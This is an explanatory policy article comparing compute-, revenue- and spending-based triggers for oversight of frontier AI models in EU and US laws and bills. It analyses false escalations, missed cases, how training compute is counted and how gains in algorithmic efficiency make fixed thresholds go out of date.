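# Single-metric and multi-criterion triggers for AI oversight: combining compute, capability and incident signals

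## What an oversight trigger is, and which ones are now in law

An oversight trigger is a rule that decides when an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the company developing it, must face closer scrutiny. That scrutiny ranges from a duty to tell a regulator that the model exists to compulsory tests, outside audits or limits on release. Governments began writing these triggers in 2023 for what lawyers call general-purpose or foundation models, which are large systems that developers train on broad data and people use for many purposes, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding agents. Very few of the thousands of these models could plausibly help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, and no regulator has the staff to examine them all, so the law needs an easy way to identify those few.

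A trigger's signal is the quantity or event it depends on. Signals can include a test score, the number of users, a company's revenue or a serious accident. An escalation is the move of a model or developer to stricter scrutiny when the signal passes the level set in the rule.

Most triggers now in law start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The figures 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP recur in the statutes. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the length of the run. Whether it also predicts what the finished model can do is much disputed.

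A composite trigger is a rule that uses two or more signals. It can require all of them or any one of them, count how many are present, check them in sequence, or add them into a weighted score. On paper, almost every trigger now in force is composite in some way, but these triggers differ considerably in how much the second signal affects whether oversight applies.

### Two kinds of error

A trigger can fail by escalating a model that does not warrant it (a false escalation) or by not escalating one that does (a missed case). Suppose a regulator applies a trigger to 100 models and, as never happens in practice, someone knows which of them warrant escalation.

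| | Warrants escalation | Does not warrant it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger escalates | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Trigger does not escalate | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all models that warrant escalation, here 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of those 10 that the trigger catches, here 6, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 90 that it escalates, here 9, or 10%. Precision, the figure a regulator would notice first, is the share of escalated models that warrant escalation, here 6 of 15, or 40%.

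People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate, but a trigger can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. In the table, most of the escalated models did not warrant escalation, even though the false-alarm rate was only 10%. A trigger's precision falls as dangerous models get rarer, even if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. If only 10 models in 1,000 warrant escalation, the same trigger catches 6 of them and wrongly escalates 99 of the other 990, so its precision falls to about 6%.

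Adding a condition to a trigger with "and" can only remove models from the table's top row. This may remove some of the 9 false escalations, but also some of the 6 correct ones. Adding an alternative with "or" can only add models to that row, and may add both kinds. A legislator who adds a revenue test to a compute test with "and" may therefore reduce false escalations but risks missing more cases.

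No one can fill in this table for a real law, because there is no agreed list of the models that warranted scrutiny. The closest thing in the American statutes is a definition of catastrophic risk. California's law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That definition describes the harm the legislature fears but gives no procedure for sorting models into the table's two columns, so the triggers themselves have to serve as that procedure.

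### The European Union: a presumption, an alternative and a way out

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

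Compute comes in only as evidence for the first condition. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Writing C for training compute, the rule as it works in practice is:

> systemic risk = (C > 10^25 AND NOT successfully rebutted) OR designated by the Commission

Under the wording of Article 51, a model below the compute threshold also meets the first condition if it has high-impact capabilities, without anyone having to make a decision. But the article refers only to "indicators and benchmarks" and sets no score for any of them, so a developer below the threshold has nothing definite to measure its model against. Although the capability test is the legal standard, the compute figure is the part a company's lawyers can easily apply.

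Under Article 52, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the argument does not convince the Commission, the classification stands. This procedure is a rebuttal, and the burden is entirely on the developer. A developer might try it for a model that was trained on video with an enormous amount of compute and is mediocre at everything else.

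The Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that the Act created to advise on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

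In deciding, the Commission must take account of seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
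- reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

This is the richest list of signals in any AI statute so far, but the Annex sets no weights, no minimum count and, except for the business-user figure, no levels. Two officials could therefore reach different decisions from the same seven facts about a model without either breaking the rule. The list also omits past incidents, so harm a model had already caused could count only through the panel's alert or the Commission's general reading of "impact".

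The European trigger already combines several criteria, but its first step is still a single number. The compute presumption applies automatically, based on information the developer holds, while every other step requires someone to act. A developer whose model is wrongly caught by the threshold has a strong incentive to correct the mistake, and lawyers to do it. If the threshold misses a model it should have caught, the developer has no such incentive, so correction depends on the panel or the Commission noticing. All else equal, the procedure will probably correct false escalations more reliably than missed cases.

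The 10^25 figure dates from the 2024 text. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, attributes the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards and the setting up of national authorities. These reasons don't concern Article 51, but they don't establish which articles were amended. The 10^25 figure is therefore best read as the one originally adopted, and a developer near the threshold should check it in the consolidated regulation.

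### The United States: one number, passed from text to text

The American figure is ten times higher, and it began as a reporting line. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the line was far lower, 10^23:

> report = C > 10^26 OR (mainly biological data AND C > 10^23)

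President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold reappeared in two California bills. *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, traces the threshold from the order to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then to its successor, SB 53. Neither bill included the order's lower threshold for biological data.

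SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and is the main American trigger now in force. On the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy in a database of AI laws, the definitions form a ladder. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. With R for revenue:

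> frontier developer = has trained, or begun to train, a model with C > 10^26
>
> large frontier developer = frontier developer AND R > $500 million

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

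The compute count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer whose model stands at 9 × 10^25 therefore crosses the 10^26 threshold by adding 2 × 10^25 of further training, even if no single run reached it.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue threshold to the existing compute threshold, so as not to overburden smaller startups. The final act sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. The bill's author also had to answer the governor's objection that SB 1047 did not protect against risks from small developers. According to MultiState, the author did so by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers, not only the large ones. In the terms of the table above, the legislature accepted some false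 escalations at the light level to avoid missed cases. At the heavy level it accepted some missed cases to avoid false escalations. This is a sensible use of two levels, since a false escalation is less of a burden where the duties are light.

SB 53 also refers to capabilities and incidents, but neither determines which developers or models it covers. Large developers must define capability thresholds (levels of measured ability at which further precautions apply), but they set their own, and only after compute and revenue have brought them under the act. The incident duties apply only to frontier models. For a model below 10^26, the act encourages a report but does not require one, so even a severe incident cannot bring a smaller model into scope. SB 53 therefore has no bypass criterion, under which one sufficiently grave observation would escalate a case by itself, whatever the other signals.

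The legislature acknowledged this gap in the act's opening findings, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of official reports, lists the first recommendations as due by 1 January 2027. The department must weigh how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good administrative tests, but a department that took them at face value would have trouble recommending any trigger other than compute or revenue.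 A developer knows its planned compute and last year's revenue before training starts, whereas a capability score is available only once there is a model to test, and incidents come later still.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have both enacted close relatives of SB 53. Neither is in force yet.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill required a model to meet two conditions, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version dropped the cost condition and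 adopted California's division into frontier developers and large frontier developers. The cost condition probably added little to the compute condition. Training cost is mostly the price of compute, so a model that meets one condition tends to meet the other.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same two figures, 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the large developer. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require covered companies to hire independent auditors, so a false escalation that would only require a company to publish a web page in another state may require an annual audit in Illinois.

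### The federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a trigger, but the change between two related texts shows where its drafters have been heading.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the revenue threshold for large developers as more than $500 million, the same as in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with those laws and notes that, unlike them, it required revenue above $50 million even for an ordinary frontier developer. A laboratory with a very powerful model but less revenue than that would have had no obligations under the draft, not even to report an accident. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the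 development of AI models for three years, which would have made its trigger the only one in the country. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that no one had formally introduced the draft as of December 2026.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models in the House as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee the same day. The bill lapses if the House and Senate do not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

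The text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), removes the revenue test from the lowest level and builds three levels in place of two. Writing S for spending on AI development, and counting both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months:

> frontier developer = has trained, or begun to train, a model with C > 10^26
>
> large = frontier developer AND R > $50 million AND S ≥ $1 billion
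>
> very large = frontier developer AND R > $5 billion AND S ≥ $10 billion

Frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones must also have a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register with the Commerce Department. Very large ones must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that the spending test keeps federal paperwork away from smaller innovators by tying coverage to large research investments.

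The bill's most interesting provision concerns how the thresholds are revised. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set each threshold so that the definitions cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not. This is very nearly a statutory instruction to maximise sensitivity and minimise the false-alarm rate, and no other text discussed here comes as close to naming both errors. However, the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

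If better algorithms let a developer reach with 10^25 operations the capabilities that used to take 10^26, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of ten to keep catching models with those capabilities. The bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, but the Under Secretary would have the power only to raise the threshold, so the most the official could do in response is leave it where it is. Article 51 lets the European Commission lower its threshold as well as raise it.

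### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill goes well beyond transparency by limiting how fast the largest developers can use AI to build better AI. It would cap the share of their computing power that goes to research and impose a delay before a new model may work on its successors. The bill does not yet set the percentage or the length of the delay, but it proposes a start date of 1 April 2027.

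Escalation would therefore cost a company far more than under any earlier rule, and so the definition of who is covered matters more too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP:

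> very large frontier developer = S > $1 billion AND has trained a model with C > 10^25

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which makes their list of its weaknesses more useful. Later they word the spending test differently, saying the $1 billion must go on research with models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer that spends $3 billion in total, $800 million of it on models above that threshold, would be covered under the first wording but exempt under the second. Under the second, it could also reduce the spending that counts by moving projects to smaller models. The wording should be settled before the bill goes any further.

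Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about the model test. The cap and the delay apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its AI research with models just under that line. They think a newly trained small model may already outperform the older, larger models that a delay of several months would leave available, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also warn that a startup not covered by the rules could do the research with a big developer's newest model, and that the developer might then get the results. Both are missed cases that the developer arranges on purpose, and they become more attractive as the duties get heavier. A threshold that worked well enough for requiring transparency reports may therefore fail badly when it determines how a company can use its computers.

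A companion bill, AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. Among other changes, it would lower the compute threshold for models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). If it passes, California's threshold will match the European one as adopted in 2024, and California will no longer use the American figure, which has survived three years and several legislatures and has California as its most important adopter.

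| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Test on the model | Test on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | C > 10^25, open to rebuttal; or designation | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | C > 10^26 | Heavier duties: revenue > $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 | C > 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; mostly effective 1 January 2027 | C > 10^26 | Heavier duties: revenue > $500 million |
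| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | C > 10^26 | Any duties: revenue > $50 million; heavier duties: > $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee | C > 10^26 | Two upper levels, each joining revenue and AI spending |
| California SB 27 | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 | C > 10^25 | Research spending > $1 billion in 12 months |

### Models or companies?

The last two columns of the table show a disagreement about what a trigger should attach to. The European rule applies to individual models, so one of a company's models can be classified as having systemic risk while another is not. The American texts start with a model and then add criteria for the company behind it, which are more detailed in the later texts.

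Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for basing triggers on the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that triggers tied to the properties of particular models fit the technology poorly and go out of date, and that regulation should instead target large developers as businesses, which a regulator could identify by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. SB 27 now uses a signal of this kind alongside a compute test.

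There are good reasons to base a trigger on a company's spending rather than on a single training run. SB 53 requires large developers to secure unreleased models, maintain internal governance, plan for incidents, and account for how they use their own models before release. Hardly any of these duties concern only one model. It would make little sense for a company's security duties to apply when one training run ends at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but not when it ends at 0.9 × 10^26. It is also harder to keep spending just below a threshold than to do so with a single run, and a company can usually tell a year ahead whether it will cross. Some of the risks that worry legislators most, such as AI systems speeding up research on their own successors, also come from everything a laboratory does with its models together.

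The objection is that a developer's size is a poor guide to danger. A small, well-funded team can train a frontier model, while a bank with a hundred thousand employees may train nothing riskier than a customer-service assistant. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request and whose ideas shaped SB 53, concludes that generic developer-level thresholds, such as headcount, are generally undesirable in the present industry. It rates training compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but advises combining it with other signals for most purposes.

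These positions are closer than they look, because "company size" covers several different measurements. Headcount and revenue describe a business in general, while spending on AI research describes the activity that creates the risk. Most of the California academics' objections to company thresholds don't apply to research spending, but it has no settled definition. Revenue is already recorded in a company's accounts. For research spending, somebody has to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier AI research, and a company near the threshold will have an interest in that decision.

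Some hypothetical companies show how much depends on the choice of trigger. The first is a laboratory with no product or revenue. It spent $2 billion last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must provide transparency and incident reports but not a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act gives the same result because its upper levels require revenue as well as spending. SB 27 would cover the laboratory. The first two results look wrong for a rule about catastrophic risk, since a developer's lack of sales does not make its model safer.

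The opposite case is a retail group with $40 billion in sales that spends $200 million a year on AI and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, it is a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. The FRONTIER Act does not cover it, because $600 million over three years falls short of the Act's spending test, and neither does SB 27. Whether the group should have SB 53's duties depends on the model, and its revenue and spending don't help answer that.

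California will soon have to decide which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), counts this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years. So far the choice has been narrower than the debate suggests, because every company test in the table applies only to developers that also meet a model test. A developer could spend $1.5 billion a year on a large family of models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have the budget of a frontier laboratory and, as far as outsiders know, might have the capabilities of one. No American rule in the table, enacted or proposed, would cover it. In Europe, it would not face the heaviest duties in practice until the Commission designated one of its models, perhaps after an alert from the scientific panel.

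## Training compute as a signal

Models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP do not meet any American trigger. How much this matters depends on what such models can do, and therefore on how well training compute predicts a model's capabilities.

### Counting the operations

There are two ways to count. One starts from the hardware:

> C = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

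*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A single A100 running at that rate for a week completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average less than their peak rate. At 40% of peak, a reasonable assumption for a large run, a developer would need about 13,000 A100s for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

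The other method starts from the model and its data:

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token.

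In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both figures. A large gap between them would suggest that the developer had made a mistake or hidden something. They also warn that there is no standard method yet for counting compute across different designs. Heim and Koessler worry less about this because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equalled only six months of growth. That is accurate enough for plotting a trend, but for a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a 15% error can determine whether the law applies.

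It is harder to decide which operations to count. Most of the computing traditionally went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and covers fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. They found that post-training usually added about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it so often that constant recounting would be impractical. However, they also cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which makes excluding post-training questionable.

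By 2025, post-training accounted for a larger share of training compute. Erben, Heim and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. By default, they would count all compute that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act goes further and includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on the European count, which is above the Act's 10^25 threshold, but it would fall below the threshold if only pre-training counted.

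### The case for compute

The advantages of training compute are mostly practical. It is known before the run begins, and Heim and Koessler point out that it is simple and cheap to calculate. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the code or the data. Because compute is expensive, a threshold affects developers with large budgets and almost no one else.

They add that the signal is hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which also removes some of the reason for oversight. This argument depends on the method staying the same, because a developer with a better method can cut compute and keep the capability.

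Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to decide which models to look at, then use tests to determine what precautions each model needs. They would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. They think most rules for AI should not depend on compute at all.

Anyone who defends training compute as "only a first filter" should care more about missed cases than about false escalations. Later testing can clear a model that the filter wrongly flags, but a model that it wrongly lets through may never be tested.

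### From operations to harm

Regulators do not care about arithmetic for its own sake. They use compute because it lies at the start of a chain:

> compute → training loss → capability → risk

The first link, between compute and training loss, is the firmest. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way, described by scaling laws, as compute rises. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach clearly lower losses. But each scaling law describes a particular way of training. Better data or a better design gives a lower loss for the same compute, so the curve moves from year to year.

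Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but the relation is loose. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This limits how useful compute is for a safety rule, because the concern is usually a specific ability, such as breaking into computer systems. Post-training weakens the relation further because it can improve a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss.

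Risk depends on the world as well as on the model. Heim and Koessler list as factors the number of people who want to misuse AI, their resources, and how well institutions can withstand attacks and failures. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous when nobody has patched their systems than when defenders have used the same model first. Capability also raises risk indirectly, because people use and rely on better models more, so failures do more harm.

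A signal weakens with each link in such a chain. If every link is linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations in between. With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.38, and compute would account for about 14% of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real values, but the example shows that three fairly strong correlations can combine into a much weaker one. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

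### Raising the line to 10^26

A year after that paper, Erben and colleagues reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models gain much of their ability by using more compute when they answer a question, which a training total doesn't count. Synthetic data also makes training compute a less clear signal, because part of what a model learns comes from compute used for another model. Developers had also begun to update their models so often that it was hard to say when one model ended and the next began.

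They still considered compute the best signal available before release, but recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a threshold should identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator could examine each one properly. They were not very concerned about models that might fall below the threshold, because the Commission can designate those individually.

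The argument about workload is sound, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold is out of date. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training figures in an essay on how laboratories might pace their own progress (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a LessWrong thread, says the figure includes post-training, citing a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

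Erben and colleagues set a threshold of 10^26 to isolate the frontier, but it would have missed most of the year's releases from a frontier company.

"Most" allows exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, those few models make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The act's transparency reports and incident duties would apply to them but not to the year's other Claude releases, some of which also advanced the frontier.

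Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware behind them. Someone with access to the records can, in principle, verify compute. Without that access, even careful observers could not tell whether some of the world's best-known models were above the American threshold.

The low figures are not due to a shortage of computers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 70 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million, less than 2% of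 the quarter's spending. The rest goes to uses such as serving customers, experiments and other training runs, none of which appears in the total for any one model.

### How quickly a fixed line ages

If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability shrinks accordingly:

> C(t) = C(0) / g^t

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated g at about six, though the rate is uncertain. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year (10^26 / 6) and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 / 36). The two-year figure is below both the European and American thresholds.

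| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

Even at half the estimated rate, a model equal to one at today's American threshold would take less compute to train than the European threshold in little more than two years, and a legislature can easily take that long to pass a bill.

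This calculation probably overstates what a small run can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Gains measured on the largest runs may therefore shrink when someone tries to rebuild the same capability with much less compute. If only a fourfold yearly gain survives the move to a smaller scale, the requirement falls to 6.3 × 10^24 after two years, which is more than double the first answer but still under 10^25.

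The best methods are also trade secrets for a time, so the formula applies to the leading laboratories first and everyone else later. It tracks general capability, so predicting when a model could run a damaging cyberattack would require the rate for that skill, which could be faster or slower. In the LessWrong thread, Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed to roughly a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, which is also a guess, an equally capable model would now take about 10^26.

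Falling compute requirements also weaken verification. Inspectors who monitor large groups of chips can find a dangerous training run only if it needs a large group. backslashN calls Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on this kind of monitoring. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had missed the thresholds' purpose as a first filter, which does not have to measure risk well, and had misdescribed the laws that use them. They expected the relation between compute and risk to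 change gradually.

Events have favoured Hooker on that last point. A sixfold yearly change is hard to call gradual when legislatures leave the same threshold in place for three years. Heim and Koessler's point about function still holds, because a poor proxy can be a useful filter if someone keeps adjusting it. But the threshold has to be adjusted quickly and, to account for efficiency, lowered, whereas the JRC study recommended raising it and the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

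### What moving the line does

Raising a compute threshold flags fewer models unnecessarily but misses more that warrant escalation. In an invented example, 40 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and 12 of these also exceed 10^26. Ten models warrant escalation: six above 10^26, three between the two thresholds, and one below both.

| Threshold | Models escalated | Correctly escalated | False escalations | Missed cases |
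|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |

Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 removes 25 false escalations but adds three missed cases. Precision rises from 23% to 50%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effects. No threshold improves both precision and sensitivity, because some harmless models use more training compute than some dangerous ones.

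If better methods replaced three of the six dangerous models above the higher threshold with equally dangerous ones trained on 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would catch only three of the ten dangerous models, while the lower one would still catch nine. Efficiency gains therefore reduce the number caught by the higher threshold first, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this has already begun.

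Which threshold is better depends on what escalation involves. If it means a notification and a few pages of documentation, three more correct escalations justify 25 more false ones. If it means a full outside audit of each model, the regulator may do 40 audits badly instead of 12 well, and lose the benefit of the extra sensitivity. Erben and colleagues had full audits in mind, and their recommendation makes more sense as a limit on inspections than as a judgement about which models are dangerous.

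By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP (both 90% intervals). They also expected more models to cross each threshold each year than the year before. On that forecast, even the 10^26 threshold would eventually cover far more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine.

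The forecast assumes that developers keep building bigger models. If they get more of their progress from better methods, as Anthropic did in 2026, fewer models will cross either threshold than Kumar and Manning expected. A regulator that watched only its caseload might then conclude that the danger had decreased.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

All the thresholds in law are fixed numbers. A relative threshold would change as larger models are trained. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, or the 15 largest models. Kumar and Manning found that, on their median forecast, the first version would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is almost exactly the caseload the JRC study recommends.

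That steadiness appeals to an agency with a fixed staff. But a relative threshold tracks the largest training runs rather than a fixed level of danger. Suppose those runs grow fourfold a year while efficiency improves sixfold. The threshold then rises by a factor of 4 each year while the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls by a factor of 6, so the gap between them widens by a factor of 24 a year. A model that would be well above the threshold if trained one year could be far below it if trained the next, though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

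One company can also change the threshold for everyone. If the largest run stands at 2 × 10^26, the factor-of-ten rule covers any model above 2 × 10^25. If a rival then trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model with 9 × 10^25 drops out of scope though the model itself has not changed. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the trend across many frontier models, which would reduce such jumps. They also propose reviews twice a year.

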